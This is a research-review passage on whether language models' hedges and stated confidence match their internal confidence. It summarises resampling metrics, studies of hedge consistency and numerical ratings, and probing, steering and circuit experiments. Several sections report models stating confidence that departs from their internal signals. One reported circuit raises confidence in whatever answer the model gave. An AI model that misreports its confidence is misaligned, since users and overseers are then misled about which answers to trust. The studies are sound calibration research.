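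Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.95 in half of its answers and 0.45 in the other half, and calls every answer "likely". When asked, it correctly says that "likely" means about 70%, so it would pass the vocabulary test. Its average credence when it says "likely" is also 0.70, but its credence in each answer differs from that by 0.25. To detect this mismatch, researchers have to measure a model's confidence each time it uses a hedge.

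Tang and colleagues came a little closer to natural use. They gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measured heights and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one by choosing a phrase from a range between "almost certainly" and "almost certainly not". In their example, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, so a sensible answer is that the next height "is likely to be" below 99. GPT-4 did much better than chance but often failed to change its wording when the probability changed. The uncertainty was still in the data provided, so the model could calculate it without assessing its own reliability.

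Conversely, a model might use a hedging word consistently but not in its usual sense, for example by saying "possible" only when its credence is near 0.8. Someone who had studied the model could work out what it meant, but an ordinary reader would think the model much less confident than it is. Researchers can also infer what a word means to an agent from the gambles it accepts after using it. This inferred meaning may not match the number the agent gives when they ask for a definition.

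The surveys still limit how precisely anyone can measure faithfulness in words. To compare a hedge with a model's internal confidence, a researcher must first turn the hedge into a number. "Likely" becomes 70% on the Illinois survey and 75% on Kucharski's, so a 5-point gap between the hedge and the model's confidence may reflect only the choice of survey. A 25-point gap for "likely" is too large to explain that way, but for "possible", even a gap of that size could depend on which group of readers the researcher has in mind.

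## Experiments comparing stated with internal confidence

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a way to compare how confident an answer sounds with how confident the model is. Later experiments on hedging have largely built on it, including MetaFaith and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, two attempts to improve models' hedges.

### The gap between wording and resampled answers

The measure compares the decisiveness of each claim with its sampling consistency. To find the sampling consistency of a claim A, Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question another 20 times and count the new answers that contradict A:

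conf(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / 20

An answer may contain several claims, so its faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap over all n of them:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose a model says that an actor was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 new answers give a different year. Its internal confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If it states the year flatly and readers take this as certainty, the gap is 0.4 and the answer scores 0.6. If it adds a hedge that readers take to mean 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the answer scores 0.9. The answer would also score 0.9 with a hedge that readers take to mean 0.5, because the measure penalises understatement as much as overstatement.

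Unlike semantic entropy, this measure counts only contradictions between answers. If a model says "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half, the two answers differ in meaning, so the model would count as unsure under semantic entropy. But the answers don't contradict each other, so the model is fully confident on this measure.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that, if a model hedged faithfully, "I am confident" would mean it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean it would probably give a conflicting one. A user could check this even when nobody knows the right answer. Such a hedge is a more modest claim than a report of a credence, given the doubts about treating sampling consistency as a credence.

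### What the averaged score rewards

Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers would let a confident model score well without hedging. A model with an average internal confidence of 0.8, about the highest Yona and colleagues found on their harder set of questions, could score 0.8 by stating every answer flatly. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness scores in each bin, and give the bins equal weight. A flat assertion scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next and so on up to 0.95, so a model that never hedges gets an average of 0.5.

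They describe 0.5 as a baseline that a model can reach without paying any attention to its confidence, either by always being decisive or by choosing its decisiveness at random. But other ways of ignoring one's confidence score much higher. If a model always conveys the same decisiveness d, its expected score is

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

| How the model chooses its wording | Expected averaged score |
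|---|---|
| Always a flat assertion (1.0) | 0.50 |
| At random between certainty and total doubt (1.0 or 0) | 0.50 |
| At random from the whole scale | 0.67 |
| Always "likely" (0.7) | 0.71 |
| Always "about even" (0.5) | 0.75 |
| Always matches its internal confidence | 1.00 |

These figures assume that the model's answers cover the whole range of internal confidence. Under that assumption, a model could score 0.7 by calling every answer "likely", so a score of 0.7 is not evidence that a model is partly faithful. Researchers have to use the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence to determine whether the wording follows the confidence at all.

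### The models of 2024

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. PopQA asks about people and works such as films, many of them obscure, and Natural Questions consists of real users' queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged any answers, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Resampling often produced contradictory answers, so the models were not certain of everything they said.

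When prompted to hedge where they were unsure, the models hedged some answers, but their scores ranged only from 0.51 to 0.70. Gemini Ultra got the highest score, on PopQA. With the same prompt, it scored 0.59 on Natural Questions, and adding worked examples of good hedging to the prompt lowered its PopQA score to 0.53. Even in two of the best-scoring cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with internal confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and did not hedge others that they often contradicted.

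The prompt could also change the answer itself. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, one model answered Harold Pinter, without hedging. When the prompt included worked examples of hedging, it answered that the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. Comparing the two answers doesn't show how the model would hedge the same claim under each prompt, so a researcher has to measure the internal confidence of each answer separately.

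The scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer, so a model that declined exactly the questions it was least sure of would get no credit for it. Refusals rose from 1% under the ordinary prompt to 10% under the instruction to hedge.

In their 2026 paper, Yona, Geva and Matias still describe language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

### Hedges judged by the model's own usage

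A model that uses hedges consistently but in unusual senses would fail this test. Liu and Cohan tested whether models are at least consistent by their own standard. For each hedge, they average the internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses it on a given task, and call the result the hedge's marker internal confidence. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "I think" is 0.7. They also calculate a value for sentences without a hedge.

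Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets that ranged from obscure facts to science exams. They prompted the models to answer briefly and use at most one hedge per sentence. They measured internal confidence with 20 resampled answers and left out hedges that a model used fewer than ten times.

The table gives their main results for five of the models and simple averages for all 13. Error is the average distance between a hedge's value and the internal confidence of new sentences containing that hedge, from either the same task or a different one. Spread is the standard deviation of a model's hedge values within a task, divided by their mean. The rank correlation measures whether a model's hedges keep the same order from one task to another.

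| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
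| Average of 13 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

An error of 0.12 within a task doesn't show that the hedges carry information. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 1.0 in nine answers out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth, and picks its hedges at random. Every hedge will have a value of about 0.95, and the average error will be 0.09, roughly the same as for the two Gemini models in the table. The error is low because the model's confidence rarely varies.

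The spread is more informative. If a model's hedge values average 0.75, a spread of 0.20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15, so most of its hedges fall in a fairly narrow band. Some narrowing is natural, because an agent usually gives the answer it thinks most likely and has little reason to call it "highly unlikely". But the models' internal confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, which is much more variation than their hedges expressed.

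The rank correlations, which seem to show that models at least order their hedges consistently, depend heavily on the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the average dropped from 0.73 to 0.39. A reader who knows these models can therefore learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but usually much less from which hedge it is.

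For Qwen3-32B, Liu and Cohan publish the values of six hedges on every task. Three of the hedges on four of the tasks are enough to show the problem:

| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Detecting false answers (HaluEval) | Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | Science exam (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

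Within each of these tasks, the model is more confident when it says "probably" than when it says "possibly", as it should be. But it is far more confident when it says "possibly" on the science exam than when it says "probably" about obscure facts. A reader would need to know how confident the model usually is on that kind of question to interpret either word. Since people typically take "possibly" to mean 50% or less, the model also greatly understates its confidence when it uses the word for science questions.

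The prompt may partly explain this understatement. Each model was instructed to express its uncertainty "by precisely hedging your answer" and to "provide only your hedged answer", so a model that was sure of an answer could reasonably have added a hedge just to comply. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although its internal confidence was 1.0. The result shows how models hedge when told to, and they may hedge differently without that instruction.

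### Hedges measured against accuracy

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) defined the confidence of a hedge as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model says "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are correct, the phrase's confidence is 80% for that model. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets covering common knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law.

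The pattern was much like that in Liu and Cohan's later results. Using a hedge's past accuracy to predict its accuracy on new questions gave an average calibration error of 8 percentage points on the same dataset and 18 points on different datasets. The average rank correlation across datasets was only 0.21. More accurate models used hedges more consistently, though seven models are too few to establish a trend.

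Both studies found that a hedge's value rises and falls with how well the model does on the task overall. In the 2025 study, the correlation between the two averaged 0.76. This is consistent with models choosing hedges partly out of habit. If a model says "likely" in a fixed share of its answers whatever the subject, those answers will be more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared hedges with numbers. When the models stated percentages, the average calibration error was 17 points, twice the error for hedges on the same datasets. But this comparison favours hedges, because the researchers inferred each hedge's meaning from the model's past results and took each percentage at face value. A model that always said "90%" and was right 70% of the time would have an error of 20 points, which would disappear if the researchers also inferred the meaning of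 "90%" from past results.

Accuracy cannot replace internal confidence in a test of faithfulness. Suppose a model says "fairly certain" whenever its credence is 0.8, but it is badly overconfident about law. Its answers with that phrase might be 80% accurate on common knowledge and 50% accurate on legal questions. Under the 2025 method, this would count as inconsistent use of the phrase, although the model reported its credence faithfully in both cases. Liu and Cohan's results are more relevant here because they compare hedges with the model's own confidence, and they show that hedges shift on that measure too.

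### Numerical reports

Numerical confidence ratings avoid the need to interpret words. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions from ten tasks and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. For the eight tasks with fixed options, such as the letters a to d, they measured internal confidence as the probability of the model's chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the letters offered. For the other two tasks, which called for free answers, they used semantic entropy over five sampled answers.

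Comparing stated with internal confidence is valid only if both refer to the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) states this rule explicitly and notes that researchers break it when they score the probability of the correct answer rather than that of the answer the model gave. Zhang and colleagues followed this rule on the fixed-option tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that stated and internal confidence correlated more strongly in averages than on individual questions. When they averaged each model's confidence on each task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. When they compared individual questions, the mean correlation was only 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone deciding which of a model's answers to check, because that person needs to know how confident the model is in each answer.

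The higher figure comes partly from mixing two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher stated and internal confidence than base models, so pooling them creates a correlation even if neither kind reports its confidence well. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models alone and close to zero among instruction-tuned models.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
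|---|---|---|
| Correlation on individual questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance. The difference in distance is small and barely statistically significant, while the difference in calibration error is large and clear.

Instruction-tuned models stated more overconfident numbers than base models, and most of the difference seems to come from their higher internal confidence. Internal confidence averaged 0.88 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.57 to 0.60 in the base models, although the instruction-tuned models were no more accurate. Its calibration error was 0.29 in the instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 in the base models. The instruction-tuned models' stated numbers also departed further from their internal confidence,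 but this contributed only slightly to the numbers' greater inaccuracy. An instruction-tuned model trained to report its internal confidence perfectly would therefore still be overconfident.

Stated confidence also responded to things that should not affect it. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with short remarks placed before the questions. Praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised average stated confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 and lowered its correlation with internal confidence from 0.27 to 0.13. Harsh criticism and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised stated confidence. Telling the models to make their numbers reflect their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

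The average of 0.135 may be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues used three of the tasks to search for prompt wording that gave good accuracy and correlation. The models were also fairly small and are no longer near the frontier, so the figure may not apply to today's strongest systems.

### Scores crowded near the top

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that some information about the model's internal confidence does not reach the user. This happens mainly because models use very few of the available numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 different values. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of a model's reports.

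Suppose a model gives six answers with internal confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. It states "90" for the first five and "100" for the last. Its stated confidence never falls as its internal confidence rises, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.65. A user who wants to check every answer below 0.75 can't tell which ones those are, because the answers at 0.5 and 0.9 are both labeled "90". Adjusting the stated numbers later can't fix this, since any formula that converts "90" to another number will give all five answers the same one.

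The correlation is also lower when a model's internal confidences cluster in a narrow range. Many of the larger instruction-tuned models had internal confidences close to 1 on almost every question. If such a model states "10 out of 10" every time, its stated confidence closely matches its internal confidence, but the correlation is near zero or undefined. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that a model misreports its confidence. However, the gap between stated and internal confidence, about 0.27 for instruction-tuned models, was too large for clustering to be the whole explanation.

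Zhang and colleagues found that, across models and tasks, stated scores that were more widely spread correlated more strongly with internal confidence but were also further from it. A model whose stated scores range from 2 to 10 can rank its answers better and still be wrong about how confident it is in each.

When a model states its confidence as "95", it also gives some probability to other digits in each position. These probabilities contain some of the information lost in the stated number, but a chatbot's user sees only the number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) combines the probabilities into a continuous score. The stated numbers had at most 12 different values on any dataset, while the new scores had at least 630 and were more useful.

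The practical value of the information that survives in stated confidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues had one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answer each question 16 times, then took a vote weighted by stated confidence. Accuracy was 78%, compared with 73% when votes counted equally. But only the weighted vote used a prompt that asked for confidence, so the request itself may have improved the answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and found none that reliably beat a simple majority vote. The two kinds of vote gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases.

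### Stable errors and habits

Most experiments on hedges treat repeated agreement as a sign of confidence, but a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), different people ran GPT-4.1 repeatedly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong in every person's runs. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined a model's consistent but incorrect answers when the wording or format of a question changed. In 78% of these cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

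Reasoning before answering can make agreement between answers and token probability less reliable signs of correctness. Althoubi ran the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be the same with reasoning on. In some cases, a high token probability for the answer went with being right when reasoning was off and with being wrong when it was on.

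A stable error that a model states confidently does not count against its faithfulness, and Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes". But a model may repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to its confidence in the content, which is a problem for the experiments. When the GPQA researchers shuffled the order of the options, they found that a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Suppose a model picks C out of habit in all 20 samples. Its sampling consistency is 1.0, so the measure would penalise it for saying "I'm not sure", even though that might be true. Asking the question again with the options in a different order would expose the habit.

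### Model judges

Researchers usually have a language model score the wording of answers, rather than have people read thousands of them. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra, which was also one of the models they tested. Its scores for common hedges generally matched the results of the University of Illinois survey. They also used it to label whether answers contradicted each other. Confidence scores based on its labels had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels, though they checked only 100 examples.

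Judges do worse on varied text. Liu and Cohan compared eight judges' ratings of 800 passages with average human ratings. The best judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correlated at 0.68 with the human ratings, and GPT-5 at 0.55. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 on these passages, but Gani and colleagues obtained 0.88 for the same judge on short texts. A judge's accuracy on one kind of writing is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

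The judge's prompt can introduce errors too. Liu and Cohan took theirs from earlier work, and it includes scored sentences as examples for the judge to follow. According to one, there is "little chance that anyone other than" the novelist José María Arguedas directed the film *Mata*. The sentence expresses near certainty that Arguedas directed it, but the prompt gives it a score of 0.129, apparently because "little chance" on its own means a low probability. A judge that learns from this example may score the hedging phrase instead of the meaning of the whole sentence.

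Liu and Cohan's marker internal confidence avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to decide how confident a hedge sounds. It still relies on models to find the hedges and detect contradictions. In one GPT-5 answer, they recorded "often" as the hedge in a sentence saying that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae. There, "often" describes how frequently something is true, not how sure the model is that the sentence is true.

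### Short answers and long ones

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers. The models Yona and colleagues tested answered in one sentence, Liu and Cohan asked for no more than two or three sentences, and eight of Zhang and colleagues' ten tasks had a few fixed options as answers. Agents write longer reports, in which some claims depend on others, and two reports on the same task may contain different claims.

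The choice of scoring rule matters more when resampled answers omit a claim. Yona and colleagues' formula counts an omission as agreement because the answer doesn't contradict the claim. Liu and Cohan count it as half a contradiction. If 10 of 20 resampled reports omit a claim and the other 10 support it, the internal confidence is 1.0 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second.

Gani and colleagues adapted the method to the long written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. They keep the reasoning up to a given step, have the model continue from there ten times, and count how many continuations are consistent with the original step. This measures whether the step is stable given the reasoning before it. An early mistake can make every later step look confident, because each continuation starts from the same mistake.

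Gani and colleagues tested seven models this way and found that reasoning training did not by itself make models more faithful. For the two models with full published results, faithfulness scores averaged 0.66 and 0.67 when internal confidence was estimated from resampling, but between 0.73 and 0.78 when it was estimated from activations or token probabilities. Gani and colleagues average only over the range of internal confidence that each model uses, so their scores aren't comparable with Yona and colleagues'.

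Faithfulness and calibration can diverge widely in long answers, as they did for one of the two models, QwQ-32B. On a set of very difficult expert questions, its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while the three measures of its internal confidence were 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82. Its wording therefore understated its internal confidence, but only 11% of its final answers were right. Matching the wording to its internal confidence would have made the wording more decisive and even more misleading about how likely the answers were to be right.

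## Measurements inside the network

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its resampled answers shows whether the two agree, but not how the model arrived at the number it stated. With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the activations as the model produces that number, and change them to see whether the number changes.

Researchers use four main tools. A probe reads a quantity from the activations. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Patching copies activations from one run into another. Attention blocking cuts selected links in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. A probe can show only that information is present, while the other tools can show that the model uses it.

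### Where a stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests two hypotheses. The first is that a model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. The second is that it assesses the answer while producing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked. If the second is right, the model has an assessment to report before anyone asks for one.

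The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The text contained, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon after which the model gave a confidence label. A model can't use later tokens, so its processing at the line break can't be affected by the rating instructions. A confidence signal there would be evidence that the model stores its confidence before a rating is requested.

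Kumaran and colleagues steered the model using the difference between its activations for high- and low-confidence answers. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where the model states its confidence, also worked, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect. The confidence signal thus appears first at the line break and then, in deeper layers, at the colon.

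Patching gave the same order. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, stated confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, and restoring them at the final colon recovered nearly all of it.

The line-break activations might hold only the content of the answer, from which the model later computes its confidence. To test this, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence one, leaving the question and answer unchanged. Stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with the same confidence caused only a general disturbance. Since the content differed in every swap, content alone can't explain why confidence moved towards that of the answer the activations came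 from. But the swaps don't rule out that the activations hold a property correlated with confidence, such as how familiar the subject of the question is.

Blocking attention between tokens showed how the information travels. With a short prompt, cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control cut did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and took effect about six to eight layers earlier. The model therefore seems to gather its assessment from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it at the colon. With the original prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Each cut left most ratings unchanged, and Kumaran and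 colleagues describe storage as the dominant route, not the only one.

They found similar results in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and on questions from mathematics and other subjects. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, patching and swaps also suggested that the line break carried confidence information. Overwriting the line break alone had little effect in that model, because the reasoning text carried confidence information too.

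### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while a probe at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence also didn't change when they steered, patched or overwrote the activations at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. They infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, in a computation separate from the one that produced the answer.

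The lack of any effect at that token is better evidence than the probe's result, because a probe has thousands of numbers to work with and could be expected to explain more than six summary measures do. Drawing on more information also does not make the stated confidence more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

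This result affects how to interpret the behavioural experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely correlated with token probability on individual questions. If stated confidence reflects a separate assessment, the low correlation could mean that token probability is the wrong comparison, rather than that the models misreport their confidence.

### Two directions nearly at right angles

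Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked how the signal for stated confidence relates to information about accuracy. The activations at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A simple probe finds a direction in this space and measures how far along it the point lies.

Researchers trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, using the model's activations before it began to answer. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 (a cosine of 0.04 is an angle of about 88 degrees).

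At this angle, moving the activations 10 units along the confidence direction changes the accuracy reading by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 units. A model's stated confidence can therefore change a lot while its accuracy signal stays almost the same.

The right angle is about what chance would produce. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016. Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets, so the network doesn't seem to separate the two signals any more than chance would.

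Readings along two directions can still be correlated when the directions are at right angles. North and east are at right angles, but a driver heading north-east moves further north and further east at the same time. When Miao and Ungar compared the two sets of readings across questions, even the best-matched combinations correlated at no more than 0.40. With the ten accuracy directions removed from the activations, the probe for stated confidence also kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. These checks give better evidence than the angle does that stated confidence makes little use of the accuracy signal.

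The relationship also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases. The cosine was as high as 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but it fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, so the two directions were then partly opposed. They call this "reasoning contamination", which doesn't fit well because their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being asked to solve the problem may have been enough to change the activations.

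### Steering stated confidence towards accuracy

To build a steering pattern, Miao and Ungar asked each question with eleven different notes attached. Some told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and others told it to trust its reasoning. For each question q, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated low confidence (below 25%) from those when it stated high confidence (above 75%). They averaged these differences over all the questions Q that had both kinds of response:

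v = (1/|Q|) × Σ [mean(h | high) − mean(h | low)]

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. During a new response, the researchers rescaled v to the typical size of the activations and added α times the result to h. The value of α sets the strength and sign of this change. On mathematics problems, raising α from −0.75 to 0.75 increased Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 23% to 99%.

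They then chose a different strength, α, for each question. The accuracy probe estimated the probability that the model would answer correctly, and a curve fitted on other questions gave the α that would make the model state roughly that probability. The table shows the ECE on mathematics problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Stated confidence | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
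| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Steering removed between 70% and 91% of the calibration error. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge needed for good confidence reports but fail to express it. The experiment shows that the activations contain information about accuracy and that researchers can control the stated number. But the target came from a probe that the researchers had trained on the models' results, and they chose the steering to produce that target. They could have printed the probe's estimate directly. The improved numbers are therefore the researchers' estimates of the models' reliability, and it remains open whether the models had any such credences.

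### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

A circuit is a set of components in a network whose connections together produce some behaviour. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) looked for circuits that raise stated confidence when an answer is wrong. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. They then replaced each wrong answer in the text with the correct one and measured confidence again. To look for the circuits, they used only the cases in which confidence fell sharply, meaning that the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

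Researchers measured a model's leaning towards high confidence as the average raw score it gave to ratings between 70 and 99, minus the average for ratings between 0 and 30. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried this leaning. Each model has more than 500,000 connections, but removing the 3,000 most important eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same for every set of questions used.

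Steering only ten components improved calibration. On PopQA, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. On the MMLU exam questions, the best reductions were 33% and 57%. However, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the questions and answers were the same at both strengths, the steered ratings almost certainly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Strong steering seems to have pushed the ratings towards the model's overall success rate.

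Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit responds to truth. They replaced Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA with four kinds of substitute. In their example, the model was asked what Henry Feilden's occupation was and answered "architect".

| Substitute | Example | Average change in leaning towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | Political leader | −8.24 |
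| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount no matter what replaced the model's own answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in what the model has said, whether or not it is true.

This is a serious fault in calibration but not clear evidence of unfaithfulness. An agent that sincerely believed Feilden was an architect would also lose confidence when it saw either "politician" or "priest". Its high rating for "architect" would then be a faithful report of a false belief. The result for "board game" is harder to explain this way, because such an agent should reject an absurd occupation much more firmly than a plausible one.

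The result also applies only to the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence, apparently through a different circuit. None of the ten leading components they found behind those increases matched the ten they had found before.

All these experiments concern numbers or fixed labels, but most users see hedges. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) applies similar methods to wording. It searches the activations of Qwen3-4B for features that favour "is" and "did" over "might" and "could", then intervenes on those features.

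### Probes on a forecasting model

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, compared stated probabilities with probes on a more practical task, forecasting. Eternis-Forecaster 8B reads news articles, reasons in writing, answers a question about a future event and states the probability that its answer is right. Its prompt says that it will be scored with the Brier rule, so its best strategy is to state its true credence. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would be correct, and did the same for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

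| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated probabilities in all three cases. Eternis-Forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. But its stated probabilities ranked its answers as well as the probe did. The probe was calibrated by training on past outcomes, and a formula that rescaled the stated probabilities using the same outcomes might have done nearly as well.

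Sarfati and colleagues used mathematics problems to test a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. They rescaled its stated confidence using past results and compared it with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The rescaled confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe was better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

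The advantage in ranking is more interesting because rescaling can't produce it. For GLM-4.5-Air, it remained after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning revealed the probability, so the model's activations contained information about correctness that was missing from its stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage could have been due to chance.

The researchers also found that forecasts were largely fixed before the written reasoning began. They gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately. On 67% of questions in the main test set, the forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. The match rates were 64% and 56% on two sets of news questions unlike its training data. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the forced answer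 was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

Stated confidence was just as settled. Its average was almost the same with and without reasoning, and the rank correlation between the two across questions was 0.90. The articles were already in the prompt, so the model may have weighed the evidence before writing anything, and the number it gave without reasoning could still be an informed judgement. But when a user reads a page of reasoning followed by "70%", the reasoning may not have produced the number.

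Removing articles that the prompt supplied as evidence showed that a model's stated probability can change without a matching change in its written reasoning. In 460 cases, removing one article moved the smaller model's stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of them, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's reading of the activations moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of those 107 cases.

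### What a probe for correctness detects

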